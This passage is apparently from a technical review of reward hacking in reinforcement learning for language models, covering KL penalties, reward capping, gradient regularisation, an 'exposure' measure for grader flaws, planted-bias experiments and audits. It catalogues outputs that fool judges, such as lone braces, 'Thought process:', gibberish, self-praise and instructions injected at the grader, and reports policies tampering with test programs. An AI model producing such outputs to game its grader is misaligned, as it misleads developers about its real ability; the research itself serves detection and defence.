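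Later experiments disagree about how much a penalty helps. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) raised its weight from 0.01 to 0.1, which lowered the proxy reward and improved the answers. Liu and colleagues tried weights in the same range, but none stopped their policies from hacking judges that grade without reasoning. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) found that adding a penalty worked better than early stopping alone. They trained policies to follow general instructions and stopped every run early, based on the policy's win rate during training. Answers from a policy with 3 billion parameters beat the reference answers 44.2% of the time without a penalty and 52.8% with one. Two smaller policies gained four and six percentage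 points.

The accuracy lost to a KL penalty is easiest to see when the reward is accurate and the penalty has little to prevent. Ackermann and colleagues trained policies on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with a rule to check the final answer and further rewards for correct formatting. A KL penalty reduced the final accuracy of a policy with 0.5 billion parameters from 52.1% to 44.2%, but that of a policy with 1.5 billion parameters only from 72.9% to 72.4%.

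Developers can recover some of this by periodically replacing the frozen copy used to compute the penalty, as DeepSeek did every 400 steps for R1. Ackermann and colleagues tested these resets on a summarising task with a separate gold reward model. Resets raised the win rate of a 1-billion-parameter policy from 62.2% to 78.1%. Two of the other three policies improved by 8 and 16 points, and the last got slightly worse. In theory, training to convergence with k resets should lead to the same policy as one run with a penalty k times weaker, but none of the weaker penalties tested did as well. Training with resets takes many more steps, because each stage has to continue after the reward has levelled off.

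Early stopping doesn't restrain every update as the penalty does, but the developer has to know when to stop. The proxy reward doesn't show when quality starts to fall, and checking against a gold standard is expensive. The right stopping point also varies widely. In PPO training with unshaped rewards, Fu and colleagues saw hacking begin after about 10,000 training examples with a 2-billion-parameter policy and after about 1,500 with a 9-billion-parameter policy, each trained with its own reward model. The larger policy's win rate then fell to zero.

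Karpathy's estimate of 10 or 20 steps is not far from these figures when converted to answers, since 20 steps came to 5,120 answers in Lyu and colleagues' runs, but the settings differ too much for a closer comparison. In the same experiments by Fu and colleagues, a policy trained from Alibaba's Qwen3-4B showed no lasting hacking, so a limit set for the worst case would have prevented some real improvement.

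### Capping the reward

Another approach leaves the policy free to move but makes very high scores worth little more than high ones. Fu and colleagues compared several ways to do this, and their own method, Preference as Reward, did best. It takes the reward model's score r for the policy's answer, subtracts the score r₀ of an answer from the starting policy, and passes the difference through a sigmoid function:

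reward = 1 / (1 + e^−(r − r₀))

This is the Bradley–Terry probability that a rater would prefer the policy's answer to the starting policy's. Suppose the starting policy's answer scores 1. An answer that also scores 1 gets a reward of 0.50, one that scores 3 gets 0.88, and one that scores 8 gets 0.999. The first two points of improvement raise the reward by 0.38, and the next five raise it by only 0.12. Flattening the reward at high scores makes sense because, in these experiments, the reward model's preferences matched those of the outside judge up to a probability of about 0.8 and became unreliable above it.

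The main comparison used a 2-billion-parameter policy trained with PPO for one pass through about 33,000 prompts. DeepSeek-V3 then compared the trained policy's answers with the starting policy's. The win rate is adjusted for length, and 50% means no improvement.

| Reward used in training | Win rate after one pass |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Score clipped to one standard deviation either side of the running mean | 0.0% |
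| Score rescaled between the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Preference as Reward | 70.8% |

Clipping may have failed because its limits follow the running mean, so the ceiling rises with the policy's scores. A fixed ceiling on the raw score did reduce hacking in a separate test. When Fu and colleagues extended training to a second pass, the rescaled method's win rate fell, while Preference as Reward's stayed fairly steady.

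These results come from the end of training, so they overstate the difference for a developer who could stop at the right moment. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their method has little effect on a run's best policy. It keeps the policy near its best for longer, so the timing of the stop matters less. In their runs, the shaped reward also levelled off while the win rate was still high, which gives developers a signal to stop that needs no outside judge. On 200 comparisons, one such judge, GPT-5-nano, agreed with each of two authors about 75% of the time, and the two authors agreed with each other 78% of the time.

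The benefit was smaller with GRPO. For an 8-billion-parameter policy, the win rate fell from about 68% to 52% with the raw score and ended near 62% with the shaped score. Fu and colleagues think their method helps PPO mainly by stabilising the extra network PPO uses to estimate the expected score, and GRPO has no such network. GRPO may also undo the flattening, because dividing by the group's standard deviation magnifies tiny gaps between scores.

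Shaping can also lower quality when the reward is sound. With GRPO and Qwen3-4B, the final win rate was about 84% with the raw score and about 81% with the shaped score. Kwa and colleagues object more generally that capping the reward is an error when the true stakes are very uneven. Their example is a stock-trading agent that would have no reason to avoid huge losses. The sigmoid flattens low scores as well as high ones, so a policy that gives dangerous medical advice may lose hardly more reward than one that gives a merely poor answer.

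### Penalising steep gradients

Ackermann and colleagues also tried to steer training away from policies whose answers the grader is likely to misjudge, instead of keeping the policy near its starting point. Suppose a grader gives a wrong answer full marks only when it contains a particular arrangement of brackets. If a policy has learned to write this answer, a small change to its parameters may disturb the brackets and lose the marks. A correct answer can usually be reworded a little without losing marks. A reward that drops steeply when the parameters change slightly is therefore more likely to come from a grader error.

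Their method, gradient regularisation, adds a charge for steepness:

maximise  J − γ ‖∇J‖²

J is the average score, ∇J is its gradient with respect to the policy's parameters, and γ sets the size of the penalty. To estimate the penalty's effect, the algorithm computes the gradient, moves the parameters a tiny distance along it, and computes the gradient again. It uses the same answers both times, so this adds little computation. In one set-up, generating the answers took 7.4 seconds per step, and the penalty increased the update time from 0.06 to 0.15 seconds.

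They tested the method on GSM8K, replacing the rule with a judge, a Qwen2.5 model of 1.5 billion parameters. The judge was given the problem, the correct solution and the policy's reasoning and answer, and it scored correctness from 1 to 5. The policy also received rewards for formatting. Without regularisation, the judge's score rose sharply while the smaller policy's true accuracy peaked early and then fell. The policy had learned to confuse the judge with extra brackets and invented HTML tags, even though the judge had the correct solution.

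| Training against the judge | Accuracy, 0.5-billion policy | Accuracy, 1.5-billion policy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No regularisation | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 41.0% | 67.8% |

Without regularisation, the larger policy lost nearly all its initial ability. The KL penalty prevented this, and gradient regularisation did better still. But even the best of these policies scored well below those trained with the rule and gradient regularisation, which reached 56.2% and 75.7%. The comparison with the KL penalty is not quite even, because Ackermann and colleagues tried two learning rates for gradient regularisation but report only one for the penalty. They tuned neither method's strength on this task. The figures for the larger policy come from a single run.

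When the reward came from a rule, the KL penalty reduced accuracy, but gradient regularisation raised it by four points for the smaller policy and three for the larger one, apparently because it stopped the policies from concentrating on the formatting rewards. The results depend on the value of γ. In one summarising experiment, the win rate was 58.4% at the best value and 47.6% at ten times that value. Gradient regularisation can also make a smaller judge sufficient. The smaller policy did about as well with gradient regularisation and the 1.5-billion-parameter judge as it did with a 4-billion-parameter judge and without gradient regularisation.

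The size of the gradient may also serve as a warning, because without regularisation it increased when hacking began. But not every error produces a large gradient. For example, a judge that overrates long or confident answers will still overrate them after almost any rewording. Ackermann and colleagues did not observe such a case, but they warn that gradient regularisation could then push the policy towards reward hacking, and the size of the gradient would not reveal it.

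## How a policy comes upon a flaw in its grader

In the experiments by Fu and colleagues, hacking began much earlier in some runs than in others. The grader's faults alone can't explain when hacking starts, because a fault has no effect on training until the policy writes an answer that triggers it. Suppose a grader gives full marks to any Latin poem, whatever the question. A policy that never writes Latin poems never earns those marks, so training can't reinforce writing them.

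### Random and systematic errors

Some grading errors have nothing to do with what the answer says. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, added errors of this kind while training an 8-billion-parameter policy to write short Python programs. The reward came from test cases, also called unit tests. For each group of 16 answers to a prompt, the researchers inverted every test result with probability p, and they made a fresh random draw whenever the policy met the prompt again. Inverting a group reverses the sign of every advantage in it, so the average advantage is

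(1 − p) · A + p · (−A) = (1 − 2p) · A

where A is the advantage under correct grading. With p at 20%, the average update still points the right way, at about 60% of its normal strength.

The policy trained with correct grading scored 0.890 on held-out problems. Grading errors lowered the score by less than one percentage point at every tested rate up to 20%, and by 2.0 points at 30%. There were so few runs, however, that the true loss at 20% could be nearly three points. At 40%, the best score was eight points lower. Errors in grading single answers lowered scores more than errors affecting whole groups of answers, because they change the ranking within a group. At a rate of 10%, these single-answer errors lowered the best score by about four points.

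A policy can't learn to cause errors like these, because they don't depend on its answers. Real graders also make systematic errors, which do. Plesner and colleagues say their artificial noise does not model such lasting blind spots. When they replaced the unit tests with a 4-billion-parameter language model that predicted whether each test would pass, the scores this grader gave kept rising, while the policy's true score peaked at 0.704 around step 40 and ended at 0.652. With a 30-billion-parameter grader, the policy reached 0.871. These are single runs, and the curves don't show what the first policy had learned to do.

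Egashira, Vero and colleagues compared the two kinds of error in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026). They trained policies to add and subtract long decimals, a task that a program can always grade correctly. They made the program accept some wrong answers, either at random or whenever the answer contained a particular word.

| Wrong answers that the program accepted | Final accuracy, 1.7-billion policy | Final accuracy, 7-billion policy |
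|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| A random half | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Any containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Any containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

When the trigger was "Certainly", the policies put the word at the start of mostly correct answers. Once nearly every answer earned the reward, it could not drive further improvement. When the trigger was "python", the policies wrote what looked like Python code, followed by an invented output, and lost the ability to do the sums.

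Whether the policy learned to exploit a trigger depended heavily on how often it produced the trigger at the start of training. The phrases "reason step by" and "let me verify" both tended to appear in answers that were worse than average. "Reason step by" was in 12.8% of the starting policy's answers, and rewarding it taught the policy to repeat the prompt, which contains the phrase, until accuracy fell to 2%. "Let me verify" was in 5.9%, and the policy trained with that trigger dropped the phrase and reached 89% accuracy. A policy tuned for chat never wrote "python" during training, so that flaw did it no harm. Policies also didn't exploit the "python" flaw when the program accepted wrong "python" answers only half the time.

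Systematically rejecting correct answers is usually less dangerous than accepting wrong ones, since the policy can learn to avoid whatever the grader wrongly rejects. One of the grading programs that Egashira and colleagues tested rejected every answer in English, and the smaller policy learned to do its arithmetic in Chinese.

In *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of grading errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) conclude that the harm depends less on how often a grader errs than on whether the policy can find and reproduce the error. They add that random errors can also do harm. In one set of experiments with a fixed training budget and a KL penalty, random errors lowered final accuracy by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending largely on the model.

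### Exposure

Lyu and colleagues put the two conditions, writing the bad answer and having it accepted, into one number. They call it the exposure of a pattern:

exposure = answers per step × share of answers that show the pattern × false-positive rate

They measure the share on the starting policy, so exposure is the expected number of rewarded answers of that kind per step at the start of training. The figures below come from two of their runs, each with 256 answers per step and two patterns that the policy tended to write.

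| Grader | Pattern | Share of answers | False-positive rate | Exposure | Exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | A lone "{" | 2.46% | 69% | 4.3 | Step 40 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Only "Thought process:" | 0.66% | 86% | 1.5 | Step 50 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | A claim to be correct, with no working | 1.40% | 90% | 3.2 | Step 60 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | A fake system message | 1.87% | 30% | 1.4 | Not within 300 steps |

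In the first run, the starting policy wrote a lone brace about 6.3 times per step, and the grader accepted 69% of them, so the brace earned 4.3 rewards per step. The policy wrote "Thought process:" 1.7 times per step, for 1.5 rewards. The grader accepted a larger share of the "Thought process:" answers, but the policy collected rewards for the brace about three times as fast and exploited it first. In the second run, the policy wrote the fake system message more often than the bare claim, but the grader rejected most of the fake messages.

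To test whether exposure predicts which flaw a policy will exploit, Lyu and colleagues varied how often the policy wrote each of 14 patterns already known to fool graders. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 examples, mostly its own correct answers. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and all 14 together made up about a quarter. The researchers prepared three such policies and rotated the percentages so that each pattern appeared once at each percentage, regardless of how easily it fooled graders.

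The researchers then ran GRPO 36 times, using seven graders that compared the policy's answer with a reference. Three of the runs were controls without any seeded patterns. Every ten steps, they measured the share of the policy's answers that were wrong and showed a pattern but that the grader accepted. They counted exploitation as having begun when that share rose by at least five percentage points for one pattern at two checks in a row.

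The policy exploited its grader in 12 of the 36 runs. In all 12, the pattern it exploited first had the highest exposure. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in only six of these runs and the highest share of the policy's answers in only two, and in five it had neither. The results of six further runs with only two seeded patterns each, including the two in the table, also matched the predictions based on exposure.

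The false-positive rate still helps show which patterns are dangerous at all. Across the 24 runs in the main comparison, an exploited pattern had a higher false-positive rate than an unexploited one about 94% of the time, and higher exposure about 97% of the time. The grader's accuracy on the policy's ordinary answers predicted exploitation correctly only 38% of the time, which is worse than chance. On hard problems, policies exploited a grader with 97.9% accuracy in all three of its runs, but exploited the model it was fine-tuned from, which had 93.3% accuracy, in only one. The more accurate grader was much easier to fool with a brace or "Thought process:", a weakness that accuracy on ordinary answers doesn't measure.

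Exposure also roughly predicted when exploitation began. For the first exploits in the 12 runs, the starting step was close to 280 divided by the exposure, so doubling the exposure roughly halved the wait. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold within 300 steps in these runs.

Exposure describes the starting policy, so it can't predict what comes after the first exploit. In the run with the brace, "Thought process:" had replaced the brace by step 300. Once most answers in a group are braces, the group's average score is close to the grader's acceptance rate for braces, and only a pattern that the grader accepts more often can score above average. In all six runs where a second pattern took hold, it had a higher false-positive rate than the first. The false-positive rate therefore matters more later in training, as long as the policy still occasionally writes the pattern.

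Lyu and colleagues also repeated four runs with one pattern blocked by a rule, to imitate a developer who patches a known flaw. Exposure correctly identified the first exploit in three of them. In the two runs where they blocked the pattern that the policy had originally exploited, the policy exploited a different one instead, with delays of only 10 and 20 steps. This supports Karpathy's view that repairing a single flaw achieves little, although the seeding in these runs ensured that the policy could find others.

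### Why only hard prompts led to exploitation

All 12 cases of exploitation occurred on hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. Lyu and colleagues ran each of 12 combinations of grader and starting policy on these problems and on easier ones, which the policy had solved five to seven times in eight. In seven of these combinations, the policy exploited its grader on the hard problems but not on the easy ones, and the reverse never happened.

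An accepted exploit has less advantage on easy problems, because honest work already earns the reward there. Early in training, the graders that could be fooled accepted about two thirds of all answers on easy problems and about a fifth on hard ones. An accepted exploit therefore had an advantage of 0.7 to 0.8 on easy problems and 1.7 to 2.0 on hard ones.

Rejected attempts at the same exploit also count against it, and these hurt more when the rest of the group is doing well. On average, a pattern gains only if the grader accepts it more often than it accepts the policy's answers in general. The average advantage is proportional to

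(f − q) / √(q(1 − q))

where f is the false-positive rate for the pattern and q is the share of all answers that the grader accepts. Take a pattern with a false-positive rate of 69%. If the grader accepts 21% of all answers, the formula gives 1.18. If it accepts 64%, the formula gives 0.10, and a pattern with a false-positive rate of 60% would actually lose ground. Some patterns on the easy problems had exposures as high as 9.4 and still didn't spread.

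A developer can't simply leave out the hard problems, since a capable policy has the most to learn from them. Difficulty may not be the whole explanation, because the hard and easy problems also came from different mixes of sources.

### What happens without seeding

None of the three control runs showed any exploitation in 300 steps, even though they used the grader that was most vulnerable overall. Without seeding, the policy hardly ever wrote the 14 patterns; Lyu and colleagues found them in 19 of 174,760 answers. Even if a grader accepted all 19, the exposure would be about 0.03, roughly 70 times lower than the lowest exposure at which any exploit took hold in their main runs.

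The study therefore shows which flaw a policy will exploit first once it has a habit of writing several kinds of bad answer, but not how often ordinary training produces such a habit. Also, 300 steps without exploitation are weak evidence about a long run. If the timing rule held at such low exposures, which nobody has tested, exploitation would begin after roughly 10,000 steps, about the length of the DeepSeek-R1-Zero run. The evidence comes from one policy of 1.5 billion parameters, working on mathematics problems with whole-number answers, and the 12 runs with exploitation started from only three fine-tuned versions of it. A stronger policy may write kinds of bad answer that are not among the 14.

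Other policies have found flaws without any seeded patterns. The policy that Huang and colleagues trained learned to exploit the fine-tuned verifier this way. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Li, Wu and Liu in which a policy was trained on mathematics against a judge that answered yes or no. Five of the ten runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers, and this behavior became fixed within about 170 steps. The runs differed in their random seeds, so chance seems to have played a large part in whether the policy found the flaw.

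Fine-tuning data can also unintentionally teach a policy to exploit its grader. In work by Khalifa and colleagues that the same survey covers, policies could earn reward by tampering with the program that tested them. The researchers first fine-tuned six models on another model's answers, 1.2% of which contained this tampering. Two of the six began tampering within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. A developer who trains on an older model's answers may be seeding patterns much as Lyu and colleagues did, but without knowing which ones.

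### Biases that come with good answers

An empty answer or a lone brace takes the place of any real attempt. A judge of essays or medical advice is more likely to overrate some feature of a real answer, such as a flattering tone. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a test environment called CHERRL, in which they plant a bias of this kind and watch the policy find it. The reward is

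reward = rubric score + 0.5 · b

An ordinary judge gives a rubric score from 0 to 1. A second judge looks only for the planted feature, and the bonus b is 1 if it finds it and 0 if not. The policy trains on the sum, but the researchers record both parts so they can see when the bonus starts to drive the reward. The rubric score serves as the gold standard. On a sample that two of the researchers scored by hand, it differed from their scores by 0.095 on average.

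Researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter policy with GRPO on two tasks, following detailed instructions and answering health questions. In each run, they gave the grader a bias toward one of four features, which were certain words, a fixed format, a warm tone and self-praise. They dated the start of hacking to the step at which the average bonus and the share of high-scoring answers with the favored feature had both passed set thresholds. Six of the eight runs showed hacking.

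| Task | Planted bias | Onset of hacking | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health questions | Warm tone | Step 68 | 1.02 |
| Health questions | Certain words | Step 91 | 0.91 |
| Instructions | Certain words | Step 116 | 1.09 |
| Instructions | Fixed format | Step 301 | 0.86 |
| Health questions | Self-praise | Step 460 | 0.57 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | Step 478 | 0.53 |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature is in good and bad answers, with a ratio of 1 meaning it is equally common in both. Wang and colleagues computed it from the first 60 steps, before any hacking had begun. If 10% of good answers and 17% of bad ones praise themselves, the odds are 0.10/0.90, or 0.11, for good answers and 0.17/0.83, or 0.20, for bad ones. Dividing the first by the second gives about 0.54, close to the figures for self-praise in the table.

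Policies found the biases with higher odds ratios sooner. A likely reason is that training reinforces good answers as a whole, including the features that tend to appear in them. The policy then writes such a feature more often, and so collects the bonus more often, even without reinforcement from the bonus itself. If the feature appears mostly in bad answers, the rubric score discourages it. Egashira and colleagues found a similar effect in arithmetic experiments, where even fairly rare phrases spread if they tended to appear in correct answers. Exposure doesn't capture this effect because it treats the policy's initial behavior as fixed.

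Six runs with one policy are weak evidence for a general rule, and the run with the highest odds ratio had only the third-earliest onset. The odds ratio also doesn't measure how common the feature is. In the two runs without hacking, the planted biases were for a warm tone when following instructions and a fixed format when answering health questions. Wang and colleagues think the policy wrote these too rarely to discover the bonus, and might have found it in a longer run. The onset also depended partly on the size of the bonus, moving from step 133 to step 70 when they raised the bonus for certain words in health answers from 0.3 to 1.0.

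The biases the policy found last did the most damage. On a benchmark of health questions, the policy scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a planted bias, and 36.1 after training with the bias for self-praise. On a benchmark of instruction following, the corresponding scores were 31.7, 33.3 and 23.7. A developer who ran a trial of 300 steps would have seen no sign of either decline.

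Although step sizes differ, these policies all took longer than Karpathy's 10 or 20 steps to start exploiting their judges, even though each judge had a built-in bonus to find.

### Finding the onset in a training log

In ordinary training the developer has only the answers and their total scores, not the two parts of the reward. Wang and colleagues built an agent, a language model that can use tools, to find when hacking begins. It reads the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores from each step. It compares answers from early and late in training to guess what has changed, then measures how common the suspected feature is at various steps to narrow down when it began to spread.

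| Run | Reference onset | Agent's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Health questions, warm tone | 68 | 75 |
| Health questions, certain words | 91 | 86 |
| Instructions, certain words | 116 | 132 |
| Instructions, fixed format | 301 | 383 |
| Health questions, self-praise | 460 | 454 |
| Instructions, self-praise | 478 | 482 |

The estimates were off by 20 steps on average. Most of that error comes from the run with the fixed format, where the feature spread so gradually that other reasonable thresholds would put the onset as late as step 443. The same language model in Claude Code, a general coding tool, was off by 33 steps on average. A simpler monitor, which looked at three answers from each of 16 fixed steps, missed the hacking altogether in three of the six runs. The agent cost about five cents per run.

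These results are promising, but the test conditions rather favoured the agent. All six logs contained hacking, so the test couldn't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm. Each run also had only one planted bias, and most of the features were easy to count. The agent sometimes got the date nearly right but the cause wrong. In the warm-tone run, for example, it blamed padding. It also worked on finished logs, so a developer would have to run it repeatedly during training to stop the hacking in time.

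### Auditing a grader before training

Lyu and colleagues propose checking before training whether a policy is likely to exploit its grader. The developer collects patterns that might fool the grader, tests how often the grader accepts each one, and samples the starting policy to see how often it writes them. Multiplying the two rates gives each pattern's exposure. In their study, testing each pattern on a grader took 471 problems, and sampling took 4,000 answers from each starting policy, about 5% of what the policy writes in one training run. Among the seeded runs on hard problems, the policy exploited its grader in 12 of the 13 runs where a pattern had an exposure of at least 1.92, and in none of the eight where every pattern was below that level.

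That level applies only to runs of about 300 steps with 256 answers per step. A pattern that doesn't appear in any of the 4,000 sampled answers can still have an exposure of up to 0.19, and by the timing rule it might take hold after some 1,600 steps. A longer run therefore needs a larger sample. The audit also covers only the patterns the developer thought to include. It would need some adapting for biases like those in CHERRL, where the developer would have to measure how much adding a feature to a real answer raises the judge's score.

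The grader's error rates can also change as the policy improves. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which a verifier without reference answers caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's, presumably because a strong model's mistakes look more convincing. The experiment involved no reinforcement learning, but a policy also gets stronger during training. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend measuring a grader's errors on the policy's own answers at both the start and the end of training, and searching separately for inputs that fool the grader.

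## What outputs that fool graders look like

An audit like the one Lyu and colleagues propose needs a list of patterns to test. Researchers have collected many, some by deliberately attacking graders and others by reading what policies wrote after training went wrong. The patterns range from a single blank space, which is the crudest, to good-looking answers that agree with the user a little too readily, which are the most plausible. Graders accept these two kinds of output for quite different reasons.

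### Empty and generic answers

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run that collapsed. A policy with 7 billion parameters answered questions from a general reasoning dataset, and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct checked each response against a reference answer. During the run, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 new questions, 94% of the trained policy's responses were just "Thought Process:", and the rest were similar openings with nothing after them. The grader marked about 90% of these responses correct. The run was a single pass through 30,000 questions, or about 234 batches, and a KL penalty of weight 0.01 didn't prevent the collapse.

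The researchers then submitted each of ten such strings as the entire answer to every question in five test sets. The strings were a blank space, three punctuation marks, two generic openings, and the word "solution" in four languages. The table gives the average false-positive rate across the ten strings for three of the test sets, and the highest rate for any single string on any of the five.

| Grader | General questions | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Competition mathematics (AIME) | Highest single rate |
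|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B-Instruct (Meta) | 66.2% | 83.4% | 89.1% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 51.4% | 87.6% | 54.0% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 10.4% | 21.5% | 3.6% | 53.6% |
| o1 (OpenAI) | 0.9% | 17.6% | 0.4% | 37.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 0.7% | 4.7% | 28.2% | 57.7% |
| general-verifier | 4.6% | 9.4% | 14.7% | 87.0% |

In tests by Zhao and colleagues, a promise to solve the problem step by step fooled GPT-4o most often, up to 53.6% of the time. A blank space fooled it up to 35.9% of the time, and a colon, the most effective punctuation mark, up to 24.4%. The paper says that punctuation alone can fool GPT-4o up to 35% of the time, but that figure is for the blank space.

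Accuracy on ordinary answers did not predict this. On 500 answers that people had also marked, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct agreed with the human marks almost as well as GPT-4o did (Cohen's kappa of 0.88 against 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Yet across all five test sets, it accepted the worthless strings more than four times as often as GPT-4o.

"Let's solve this problem step by step" is one of the most common phrases in worked solutions, so these errors can't be due to the judge never having seen such a string before, which was Karpathy's explanation for the "dhdhdhdh" episode. Familiarity may even help a string pass. On GSM8K, GPT-4o accepted the Chinese word for "solution" 25% of the time and the Japanese word only 0.5%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such words get through because they look harmless and often appear in question-and-answer data.

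One proposed explanation is that the largest graders may solve the problem themselves, find that their own solution matches the reference answer, and output "YES" without properly checking the response. Claude 4 occasionally did this. If this explanation is right, a grader that can't see the question should be harder to fool. Removing the question from the prompt lowered Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct's average false-positive rate from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K and from 54.0% to zero on the competition problems. On NaturalReasoning, a set of open-domain questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so something else must be causing most of the errors there. Graders of open questions also often need to see the question to tell whether two answers mean the same thing.

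### Symbols and gibberish that a policy found in training

Huang and colleagues trained a policy that learned to produce strings like these without any seeding. They had fine-tuned the language model in their hybrid grader on about 20,000 examples, which made it more accurate on a fixed test. To check whether it stayed accurate as the policy trained, they sampled the policy's answers to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint and had GPT-4o grade them too.

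The two sets of scores stayed close for about 450 iterations, or some 3.7 million answers. Then the fine-tuned verifier's reward surged, and GPT-4o's scores later fell steeply. The policy had begun to answer with a single character, such as "{", or with long stretches of meaningless text. The same thing happened sooner on two other datasets. The table compares this verifier with general-verifier, a model that other researchers had trained for the task. Both verifiers rechecked only the answers that the rules had rejected.

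| Training data and test | Rules alone | With general-verifier | With the fine-tuned verifier | Scores diverged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepscaleR, six mathematics benchmarks | 55.0% | 57.0% | 55.6% | About step 450 |
| Skywork-OR1, the same benchmarks | 58.7% | 60.6% | 55.5% | About step 400 |
| WebInstruct-Verified, graduate-level science questions | 41.4% | 45.0% | 35.9% | About step 200 |

On the science questions, the policy scored 36.4% before training and slightly lower after training with the fine-tuned verifier. The mathematics figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they understate the damage to the policy if a developer kept training past that point.

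Huang and colleagues then built 13 types of worthless answer and tested them on 16 verifiers, using 471 problems. Four of the types appear below. A misleading opening could be, for example, a claim that the answer is correct. An injected instruction is text in the answer meant to direct the grader.

| Verifier | Empty symbols | Gibberish | Misleading opening | Injected instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
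| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, not trained as a verifier | 23.6% | 20.8% | 21.7% | 5.3% |
| The same model after fine-tuning | 29.5% | 10.6% | 35.0% | 16.1% |
| general-verifier, 1.5 billion parameters | 5.9% | 18.1% | 22.1% | 3.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, not trained as a verifier | 29.7% | 9.8% | 30.2% | 35.2% |
| xVerify, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| xVerify, 3 billion parameters | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.4% |

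Fine-tuning halved the first model's acceptance of gibberish, but gibberish was still one of the two things the policy learned to write. This can happen because each percentage is an average over many strings and problems, and a policy needs only one string that works. The model without fine-tuning accepted empty symbols nearly as often, but the policy never exploited it. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy wasn't strong enough, though it may also have been chance.

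Huang and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct seem to contradict those of Zhao and colleagues. The model accepted empty symbols only 0.4% of the time in Huang's study, compared with about half to nine tenths of the time for most strings in Zhao's. Differences in the instructions may explain much of the gap. Huang and colleagues' standard prompt for untrained verifiers left out the question and told the grader to reject nonsense such as a random string. Zhao and colleagues' prompt included the question and told the grader to reject incomplete solutions, but didn't mention nonsense. Developers therefore can't safely assume that a false-positive rate measured with one model and prompt will hold if either changes.

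### Text addressed to the grader

Unlike an empty answer, misleading openings and injected instructions give the grader a reason to accept. The grader's instructions and the policy's answer are part of the same stream of text, and nothing in the network strictly separates them. If the answer includes an assurance that it is correct, that assurance can therefore affect the verdict much as a statement from the developer would.

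Huang and colleagues found that discriminative verifiers almost never accepted such text, and they suggest two reasons. A misleading opening can steer the reasoning that a generative verifier writes before its verdict, and discriminative verifiers don't write any. Training on verdicts alone may also teach a model to ignore features of the text that don't affect correctness.

The second explanation fits the evidence better. Zhao and colleagues' general-purpose graders also output only "YES" or "NO", and several accepted most of the worthless strings, so an immediate verdict doesn't protect a grader by itself. But a 7-billion-parameter model that other researchers had fine-tuned on 160,000 such verdicts accepted only 1.1% of the strings, and Zhao and colleagues reduced that rate to nearly zero by adding the first sentences of solutions to the training data as examples to reject. Both discriminative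 verifiers in Huang and colleagues' test also come from the xVerify family, so their training data may matter as much as their form.

The larger xVerify model also remained reliable during training. Its scores never differed from GPT-4o's by more than 0.004 on average, and the policy reached 21.7% on the 2024 AIME competition by step 550, compared with 20.4% for the best of the other verifiers. This was one run, and it ended only about 100 steps past the point where the fine-tuned verifier had failed.

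Policies also learn to write such text when a judge scores open-ended answers. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a policy that increasingly claimed its answers met the judge's criteria, even when the derivation or explanation those criteria required was missing. The judge often gave these answers high scores. When a language model regraded the answers with instructions to look for such shortcuts, the average score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. By step 600, all eight answers in 41% of groups had full marks on the criteria, so scores on the criteria no longer distinguished good answers from bad in those groups.

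Self-praise is a milder form of the same thing, because the answer may contain real work as well as praise for it. Wang and colleagues list this "self-certification" among the known biases of judges, along with a preference for long answers and for flattery. A decent answer that describes itself as thorough is harder to catch with a rule than a lone brace is.

### Features that often accompany quality

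Length, clear headings, a confident tone and agreement with a user who is right often accompany good answers. A grader that rewards these features goes wrong only when a policy produces them without the quality that usually accompanies them.

Length was the first feature that researchers found could fool graders. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), a 2024 study by Singhal and colleagues found that the chosen answers in preference data were disproportionately long, so reward models could learn to favour length. Developers responded by balancing their data, and the bias has since reversed. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics, pairing a wrong answer of about 184 words with a right answer of either 171 or 477 words. When the answers were of similar length, the oldest model, from 2023, scored right answers no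 better than wrong ones, but it usually preferred the right answer when that answer was the longer one. Several newer models tended to penalise length, so they sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long right one.

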